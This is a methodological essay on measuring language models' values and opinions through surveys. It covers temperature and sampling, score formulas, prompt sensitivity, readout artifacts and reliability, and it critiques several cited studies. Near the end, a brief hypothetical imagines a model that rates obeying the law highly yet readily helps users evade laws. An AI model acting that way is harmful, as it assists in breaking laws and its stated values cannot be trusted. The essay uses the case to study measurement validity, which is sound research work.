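Repeated samples estimate how often the model gives each answer under the chosen settings. When every reply opens with a label, a first-token readout estimates the same frequencies as sampling at a temperature of 1. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) relies on this when a model's probabilities aren't released, using the frequencies of repeated answers as unbiased estimates of them.

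At other temperatures $T$, the software samples from a changed distribution:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

In the example, a temperature of 0.3 raises the share of answers that are 1 from 40% to 57% and lowers the mean from 3.1 to 2.5. Temperature therefore affects the average answer as well as the spread, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out. In that study, lowering the temperature worsened the match with human survey averages under every prompting method.

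Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set combined probability, such as 90%. This can remove an answer altogether. At that 90% threshold, if a model assigns 92% probability to "agree" and 8% to "disagree", every sampled answer will be "agree".

Raising the temperature seems to bring a model's answers closer to people's mainly where people disagree. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 ten times whether each text in a set was offensive or abusive, and compared its answers with human annotators' votes. They conclude that higher temperatures match human distributions better. But in their results, the highest temperature matched slightly better than the lowest on two datasets and slightly worse on the third, where all annotators agreed on 86% of the texts.

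Sampling with temperature sometimes adds almost no variety. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose the two ends of a five-option list with equal probability, and it chose the first option in almost all of 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the most probable option was so far ahead that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, well above the maximum of 2 that OpenAI's interface allows.

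Researchers can't set the temperature on some commercial models. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects any value except 1. A user-compiled table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning switched off. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores these settings. A researcher who requests a temperature of zero from Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore unknowingly report sampled answers as greedy ones.

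### How many samples a proportion needs

If a model chooses an answer with probability $p$, the share of $n$ independent replies that contain it has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The error is largest when $p$ is 50%:

| Samples | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±10 points |
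| 400 | 2.5 points | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3 points |

Shen and colleagues used ten samples per question for their text method. With so few, an even split between two answers could easily look like a 70–30 majority. One of the methods in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses only five samples, while *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses 500. Fewer samples are enough when the model nearly always gives the same answer, but the researcher has to sample the model to find out whether it does.

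The final result should include the uncertainty from sampling the model's replies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks each question 100 times and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the human answers, but treats the model's distribution as fixed. The 100 replies are a sample of what the model could have answered, so the intervals are too narrow as statements about the model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* resamples the model's replies when it calculates intervals for its correlation results.

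### Four scores and a divided population

The simplest score is the mean on the answer scale. If answer $i$ has the value $i$ on a scale from 1 to $k$, and $P(i)$ is its share, then

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,P(i)$$

To compare a model $m$ with a human population $h$, researchers can square the difference between their means. Dividing by the length of the scale first makes questions with different scales comparable:

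$$d_{\text{mean}} = \left(\frac{\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_h}{k-1}\right)^2$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares of each answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h \,\|\, P_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_h(i)\,\log\frac{P_h(i)}{P_m(i)}$$

This score is zero for identical distributions, and its value generally changes if the model's and the population's distributions are swapped. It also ignores the order of the answers, which is why *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) rejects it for OpinionQA, where most questions have answers ordered along a scale.

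The 1-Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting how much earth moves and how far. With $F(i)$ as the share of answers at or below $i$, it is

$$W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lvert F_m(i) - F_h(i) \rvert$$

Santurkar and colleagues divide this by its maximum, $k-1$, and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score between 0 and 1. They number the answers with consecutive integers, so the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts the same as every other step.

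Now suppose half of a population answers 1, the other half answers 5, and the model always answers 3. The means agree exactly, so the squared difference is zero. To match the model, everyone would have to move two steps, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because the model never gives the answers that people chose. Two other models give different results:

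| Model's answers | Difference of means, squared | Wasserstein distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 2 steps | infinite |
| Always 1 | 0.25 | 2 steps | infinite |
| Each answer 20% of the time | 0 | 0.8 steps | 0.92 |

The model that answers at random does best, or ties for best, on all three scores. The Wasserstein distance is also the same for "always 3" and "always 1", because any constant answer, including that of any one person in this population, is two steps from the population on average. A distance between distributions shows whether a model's answers vary as a population's do, which matters when simulating that population. The mean and spread of the model's answers are more informative about its own position.

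Researchers avoid infinite divergences by smoothing, which gives every answer a small share of the probability. The size of that share can determine the score. If the model chooses answer 3 in all 100 samples, adding one imaginary reply to each of the five answers gives a divergence of 3.96, while adding a hundredth of a reply to each gives 8.52 for the same data. Papers that publish a divergence therefore need to state the smoothing constant and the direction of comparison.

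For questions whose answers have no order, such as which of several national goals matters most, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares), and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. Both use the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers.

### Libovický's comparison

Libovický tested how much these decisions matter, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He made the questions less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", and put them in English, German and Czech to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave only a number or first justified their answer step by step. He used greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, and compared the answers with survey data from six countries.

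These are the results for English prompts and American respondents, where lower values mean a closer match:

| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampling | Divergence, greedy | Divergence, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral, direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
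| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

These numbers can be compared with the differences between countries. The squared difference is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When Mistral reasons before answering, its squared difference from the United States is 0.022 with sampling, the same as between the United Kingdom and Czechia. With greedy decoding, it is 0.188, nearly three times the difference between Germany and Iran.

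The decoding method can change which country a model most resembles. By squared difference, Mistral's answers to the same English prompts are closest to those of Americans under sampling and to those of Chinese people under greedy decoding. The decoding method can also change how models rank by closeness to the United States. Mistral with reasoning is third under greedy decoding and first under sampling.

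Sampling reduced the squared difference in all eight rows and the divergence in all but one, Llama 3 with direct answers, so whether sampling helped there depends on the score. These results, from the paper's table, don't fit its statement that the divergence is often two to three times higher under sampling. Across all the paper's comparisons, the correlation between the two scores was 0.83 for Mistral but only 0.28 for Llama 3. The paper's definition of the divergence doesn't specify its direction or how to treat answers with a share of zero, so the figures are safer to compare with each other than with those of other studies.

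Libovický argues for reasoning with sampling because it gives the best match. For EuroLLM, however, reasoning more than doubled the squared difference under sampling, from 0.059 to 0.125. Sampling helps more consistently, but the improvement may not come entirely from greater agreement with people. A greedy answer must be a whole number on the scale, whereas an average of many answers can fall between two numbers and tends to lie nearer the middle, as human averages do. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that answered at random would average about 0.5 on every question. If a country's averages were all 0.35 or 0.65, that model's squared difference would be 0.0225, almost the same as Mistral's. Adding a random answerer to the comparison would show how much of the improvement requires any knowledge of American opinion.

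Small samples have the opposite effect and make a model look less similar than it is. If a model's answers have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference from $n$ samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{s}_m - \bar{s}_h)^2\big] = (\bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_h)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\hat{s}_m$ is the mean of the sampled answers and all values are on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has exactly the same means as the population and a standard deviation of 0.25. With one sample per question, its expected score is 0.0625, close to the difference between Germany and Iran. With 100 samples it is 0.0006. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error, because squared errors can't cancel out. Libovický found that the squared difference needed about 100 samples to become stable, and the divergence several hundred.

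### Patterns across questions

All these scores compare one question at a time. Suppose half of a population answers 5 on both the importance of religion and respect for authority, while the other half answers 1 on both. A model answers 5 and 1 in half of its conversations, and 1 and 5 in the other half. The model's distribution of answers matches the population's on each question, so every distance is zero. But no person combines the answers as the model does, and the correlation between the two questions is +1 for people and −1 for the model.

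Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this kind of difference. He ran the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treated each sampled conversation as one respondent. For every pair of questions, he calculated the correlation between their answers across the conversations, and did the same across the human respondents. This gives two tables of correlations, $C^m$ and $C^h$, and the distance between them is

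$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(C^m_{ij} - C^h_{ij}\big)^2}$$

The published values are too small to be raw sums over 143 questions, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. The distance between countries ranged from 0.64 for Germany and China to 0.95 for the United States and Iran. The distance between the models and the United States ranged from 1.17 to 2.13 with English prompts.

Mistral with reasoning and sampling had the best squared difference and divergence in the table above, but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. With direct answers, it matched American averages less well but had a smaller distance of 1.17. The overall strength of the correlations, calculated the same way from a single table, was 2.80 for Mistral with reasoning and 1.66 for Americans. If both measures use the same scale, a model whose answers were uncorrelated with each other would be at most 1.66 from the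 American pattern, so Mistral with reasoning was hardly closer to that pattern than a model with no correlations at all.

Libovický interprets the strong correlations as a sign that models answer more rigidly than people, with opinions that cluster neatly. Most results fit this interpretation, but Llama 3 with direct answers (0.90) had weaker correlations than Americans, as did Qwen with reasoning (1.52), though only slightly.

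Asking all the questions in a single conversation may also explain some of the rigidity, since the earlier answers stay in the model's context and may make later answers more consistent with them or lead the model to keep repeating high numbers. Shuffling the questions for each conversation would help separate the effect of neighbouring answers from a stable pattern of values. Asking each question in a new conversation would not work, because nothing would then link the answers to the same respondent.

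*Beyond Marginal Distributions* solves that problem by correlating the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. It also finds that matching the survey on separate questions doesn't guarantee a human pattern of correlations. The paper compares a small model given a persona for each group with versions of the same model trained on text by the group's members. The trained versions came closer to the survey on separate questions, so a researcher who scored only those questions would have chosen them. The personas reproduced the pattern of correlations better, though still poorly. Their match with the human correlations was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the trained versions and 0.999 for two random halves of the human data. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, had already pointed out that this research neglected the relationships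 between values.

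## How much of the score belongs to the model

A published value score depends on the prompt, the readout, the treatment of missing answers, the decoding and the formula, yet readers usually take it as a fact about the model. Suppose a model scores 3.1 on the four-point law question, and a researcher concludes that it considers obeying unjust laws fairly important. The argument is:

1. The model scored 3.1 with this method.
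2. It would have scored about the same with any equally reasonable method.
3. So the 3.1 describes the model.

Anyone with the data can check the first statement, but the second often goes unstated. Hung observes that papers usually describe their method once and then report the answers as properties of the model.

To test whether a score depends on the method, researchers keep the model and the questions fixed and vary the method. They then compare the change in score with the differences between models. If the law score varies by 0.2 across ten wordings, this hardly matters when the models in the study differ by two points, but it is too much variation to rank models that differ by 0.1. A change in score is evidence about the model's behaviour only if the new wording led the model to write a different answer, because the extractor can also record a different answer when the model has written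 the same one.

### Irrelevant changes against a change of persona

Schwager and colleagues compared the effect of the prompt with the effect of the persona, which a questionnaire ought to detect. They gave their 13 open models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two personality inventories: the Big Five Inventory, with 44 statements such as "Is talkative", and the Short Dark Triad, which measures traits such as narcissism. Each model answered as five people, including a 28-year-old who likes yoga, street photography and late-night coding.

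The researchers prepared five equivalent versions of each persona description, the task instruction, each statement and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). With five personas, this makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ prompts per statement for each model. The answers should change with the persona but stay the same when I–V replaces A–E.

They measured the Wasserstein distance between the answer distributions from every pair of prompts. For each component $k$ of the prompt, they then calculated how much of the variation it explained:

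$$R_k^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{total}} - SS_{\text{within}}(k)}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is based on the squared distances between all prompts, and $SS_{\text{within}}(k)$ only on those between prompts with the same version of $k$. If the answers depended on nothing but the option symbols, prompts with the same symbols would give identical distributions, and $R^2$ for the symbols would be 1. The artifact share compares the four components that should not matter with the persona:

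$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{four components}} R_k^2}{\sum_{\text{four components}} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation, the instruction 12%, the symbols 10%, the wording of the statement 4% and the wording of the persona 2%. The artifact share is 28/48, or 58%. The other 52% of the variation, which comes from combinations of components, doesn't enter the calculation.

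On the Big Five Inventory, two equivalent prompts gave answer distributions that were on average 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart on a five-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the instruction or the option symbols usually mattered more than rewording. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. The artifact share was above 50% on most items in most models, and even models with 14 billion parameters exceeded 50% on some items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

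The 50% mark is less damning than it sounds, because it compares four components combined with one. If all five mattered equally, the artifact share would be 80%. The share also depends on the choice of personas. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may include too little about the traits, and using more contrasting personas, such as a recluse and a party host, would probably lower the share without any change to the models. A study of a model's default values uses no persona, so the percentages don't apply to it. The shift of half a step or more is more worrying for such a study, because it came from changes that most researchers would consider irrelevant.

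All these figures come from the probabilities of the option symbols, so they don't show whether the models' written answers would have changed as much. In most models, 10% to 15% of the probability was on other tokens, and in the two larger Ministral models it was over 30%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B put only 0.1% and 2.2% on other tokens, but their distributions still moved by about 0.6 steps. Schwager and colleagues take this as evidence that the readout isn't responsible. This is convincing for the two Qwen models, because nearly every reply would have started with an option symbol, but it doesn't rule out the readout as a cause in the other models.

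### How much instability the readout adds

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two small GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they first scored the open models conventionally, by comparing the likelihoods of the options. They then let all seven models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

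With likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 on one set of science questions, ARC-Challenge, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged accuracies, which is too wide for that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the models became more stable too. These are the average rank correlations between templates:

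| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the two columns for the same four models. Adding three commercial models raises the correlations further, probably because the commercial models are easier to tell apart from the small open ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the order of the open models still varied considerably with the template.

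Rules can work as well as a judge if they suit the answers, so the problem is crude matching. On the MATH benchmark, a program that simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

All six benchmarks have an answer key, and none contains value questions. The judge gets the correct answer before the reply and sorts replies only into matches and non-matches. If the correct answer is A, a model that answers B with one template and D with another counts as perfectly stable. On a value survey, a change like this could be a switch from "agree" to "disagree".

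The total score can also stay stable while individual answers change. People checked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark and found that for 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. The templates kept the options in the same order, so the study doesn't test for position bias.

To find out how much the readout contributes on a value survey, researchers would have to apply two readouts to the same set of prompts. For the law question, the results could look like this:

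| Readout | Score with loose instruction | Score with strict instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Written answer, read by a person | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Here the model's written answer hardly changes, so most of the apparent sensitivity comes from the first-token readout. If the written answer had also moved by 0.9, the model itself would be sensitive to the instruction. Wang and colleagues report entropy figures from a similar design, but refusals make them hard to interpret.

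### Prompt noise on a value survey

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested value questions directly and used answers from generated text. They put ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to 12 models, telling them to return only a value. They used 30 system prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten ways of telling the model that it was a human being. They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they compared the noise with the differences between models:

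$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio is the standard deviation across seeds plus the standard deviation across prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that one run of the questionnaire can't reliably distinguish the model from the average of the group. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs (42%), including six of GPT-4o's ten questions.

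The formula is deliberately strict. If seeds and prompts each add noise equal to 0.6 of the spread between models, the ratio is 1.2. If the two were treated as independent and combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, it would be 0.85. The ratio also applies to single answers, and an average over 30 prompts is more precise. Some of the variation may be legitimate, since a combative system prompt isn't obviously equivalent to a neutral one.

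Nguyen and Ahmad then placed the models on a cultural map that arranges countries by their survey answers. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. Under the neutral prompt, the other ten all fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression, and the other tones moved them further in that direction on average. The data therefore support a broad claim about where the models lie, but not a claim that Mistral is closest to a particular country.

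Other evidence suggests that broad conclusions are safer than precise ones. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), different prompts generally gave the same result on whether a value was encouraged, discouraged or neutral in a given scenario, and mainly changed how strongly the models expressed it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares five prompt versions and reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 9.3% for a 40-item values questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in described scenarios. The tasks have different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that questionnaire results on prompt sensitivity shouldn't be applied automatically to dilemmas.

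### Five ways to measure a preference

All the changes so far leave the basic task the same. Hung changed the task itself in his study of how AI systems rank 15 outcomes concerning their own situation. He used five methods:

- **Forced choice:** the model chooses between two described outcomes.
- **Self-prediction:** the model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.
- **Numerical ramp:** the model collects points until a cost described in numbers becomes too high.
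- **Verbal ramp:** the same task, with the cost described in words.
- **Exchange rate:** the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

These methods give scores in different units, so Hung standardised the scores for each combination of model and method before comparing them. He then used generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variance in a set of measurements among its sources. These are the results for the five models with complete data:

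| Source of variance | What it means here | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A ranking that all models and methods share | 0.1883 |
| Method × outcome | Changes in the ranking that a method causes in every model | 0.3124 |
| Model × outcome | A model's own departures from the shared ranking, whatever the method | 0.0279 |
| Model × method × outcome | A model's own departures that change with the method | 0.1963 |
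| Residual | Differences between repeated runs | 0.3279 |

To see how much of what distinguishes one model from another depends on the method, Hung divided the part that changes with the method by the sum of that part and the stable part:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 0.876$$

The method-dependent share is the 87.6% in Hung's main finding. It would be above zero even if the methods measured the same ranking, because each one is imprecise. Hung therefore simulated studies in which a single fixed ranking for each model determined the results of all five methods. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and was at or below 36.5% in 95% of them, so the observed 87.6% is far higher than imprecision would explain.

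The same components show how reliable a model's measured profile would be with $n_i$ methods and $n_r$ repetitions:

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n_i} + \dfrac{0.3279}{n_i\,n_r}}$$

With one method and one repetition, $G$ is 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.051, so only about 5% of the variance in the measured differences between models' profiles would reflect differences that hold across methods. Repeating the same method infinitely many times would remove only the last term and raise $G$ only to 0.124. Hung's design, with five methods and five repetitions, reaches 0.348, and he estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 methods.

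The reliability of 0.051 covers only what sets one model apart from the others. A researcher describing a single model could also count the ranking it shares with them. This adds the outcome component to the signal and the method-by-outcome component to the error, and raises the reliability to 0.2162/1.0528, or 0.21, which is four times as high but still low.

Similar methods produced similar rankings. The rankings from forced choice and self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. The forced-choice ranking had a correlation of only 0.01 with the numerical ramp's and −0.29 with the verbal ramp's, although Hung can't rule out a scoring error in the verbal ramp result because he had to write part of that scale himself. Rewording a multiple-choice question ten times therefore tests the score within only one kind of task, even if all ten scores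 are similar.

Reliability also varied greatly by outcome. With all five methods and five repetitions, it was 0.894 for preferences about human oversight but zero for four outcomes, including memory across conversations and the deletion of a model's weights. An average reliability for a whole questionnaire can hide such differences.

### What Hung's figures can't settle

These results don't transfer directly to opinion surveys. The two ramps and the exchange rate are very different from a multiple-choice value question, and models may answer less consistently about their own shutdown than about abortion or taxation. Standardising the scores removed any overall differences between models and between methods, so the analysis covers only how models rank the outcomes. Hung had to drop three models, so the 87.6% applies only to the other five.

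Reliability estimates from so few models are also imprecise. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated a similar coefficient for six models on four safety benchmarks. It was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which covers both a useless measure and a very good one. Hung's figures of 0.348 and 38 methods are probably only rough.

Better extraction would not have removed the disagreement between Hung's methods. When he recovered answers from replies that had reached the token limit, the method-dependent share changed only from 0.876 to 0.879. This is a weak test of extraction, because nearly every reply from the five remaining models was already readable. That also makes extraction errors an unlikely cause of the disagreement.

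Extraction can matter much more in other studies. Gringras found that replacing a language-model judge with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. He also found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on several benchmarks. However, he scored the two versions differently, so the gap reflects both format and scoring.

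A readout is still necessary when a model produces no text. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns only a probability for every point on a scale. Such a model can't refuse or write an unreadable answer, but the researcher still has to turn the probabilities into one answer per respondent. In the earlier example of a model split between 1, 4 and 5, rounding the average of 3.1 would give 3, an answer with a probability of zero. In a comparison with 263 Lithuanian employees, the models' averaged probabilities were much closer to the human distributions than the rounded answers were.

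### One result out of hundreds

Researchers who must choose among many reasonable methods can pick one for its result, even without intending to. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the answers of 85 people to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He used 252 combinations of model, temperature or reasoning effort, amount of demographic information and way of presenting the questions.

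Among the real respondents, the correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. In the 232 combinations with usable results, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Some of this spread is noise. If every combination had a true correlation of about 0.2, chance alone could produce values from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 across 232 samples of 85 simulated people, but the observed range is clearly wider. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. The correlation fell to 0.00 when the temperature was lowered to 0.5, and to −0.18 when it was raised to 1.5.

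Cummins then repeated part of a study by Argyle and colleagues, in which simulated respondents had reproduced the pattern of associations in an American election survey with a correlation of 0.72. Of his 66 combinations, 53 produced enough answers for the main analysis. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one combination could have called the simulation a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

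Finding the best combination and reusing it doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins chose the combination that came closest to the correlation in half of the 85 people. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. The same procedure worked much better on the larger election survey, where the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, so small human samples probably explain part of the problem.

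His studies measure how well models imitate people. A study of models' own default answers involves just as many choices, but it has no human target to show when a combination works badly. On the law question, three instructions, two option orders, two readouts, three treatments of refusals and three scoring formulas would already give 108 analyses. If a researcher tries five and reports the one that seems most sensible, their expectations about the model can influence the score without any single decision looking wrong.

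### Reliable scores can still be invalid

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated, with the same method or a different one. Validity is whether the measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it. Nguyen and Ahmad follow classical test theory in treating reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

Low reliability limits how well a score can predict anything else. If two measures have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed

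$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

With a reliability of 0.051, a model's profile would have an expected correlation of at most 0.23 with any property that doesn't depend on the method, even if that property were measured perfectly. The profile could still predict answers to the same prompt better than this, because the same method would affect both.

High reliability can come from an extractor or a model that ignores the question, because the answer then stays the same however the question is worded. Schwager and colleagues found that some changes to the prompt had almost no effect on the smallest models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, and interpret this as a failure to process those parts of the prompt.

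Even a model that understands every question and answers consistently may not act on its answers. If it rates obeying the law "very important" in every format but readily helps users evade laws they dislike, the questionnaire reliably measures how the model answers questions about obeying the law, but is not a valid measure of how much weight the model gives the law when it helps someone.

Whether a score is valid depends on how it will be used. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider simulated respondents' answers valid for a purpose if those answers support the same interpretations as human answers would. When the purpose is to describe a model, the test depends on where people will use the model. A forced-choice score meant to predict a model's decisions in a moderation program only has to stay the same when the researcher repeats the program's prompt on similar cases. A score meant to describe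 the model's behavior in conversations also has to agree with its free replies.
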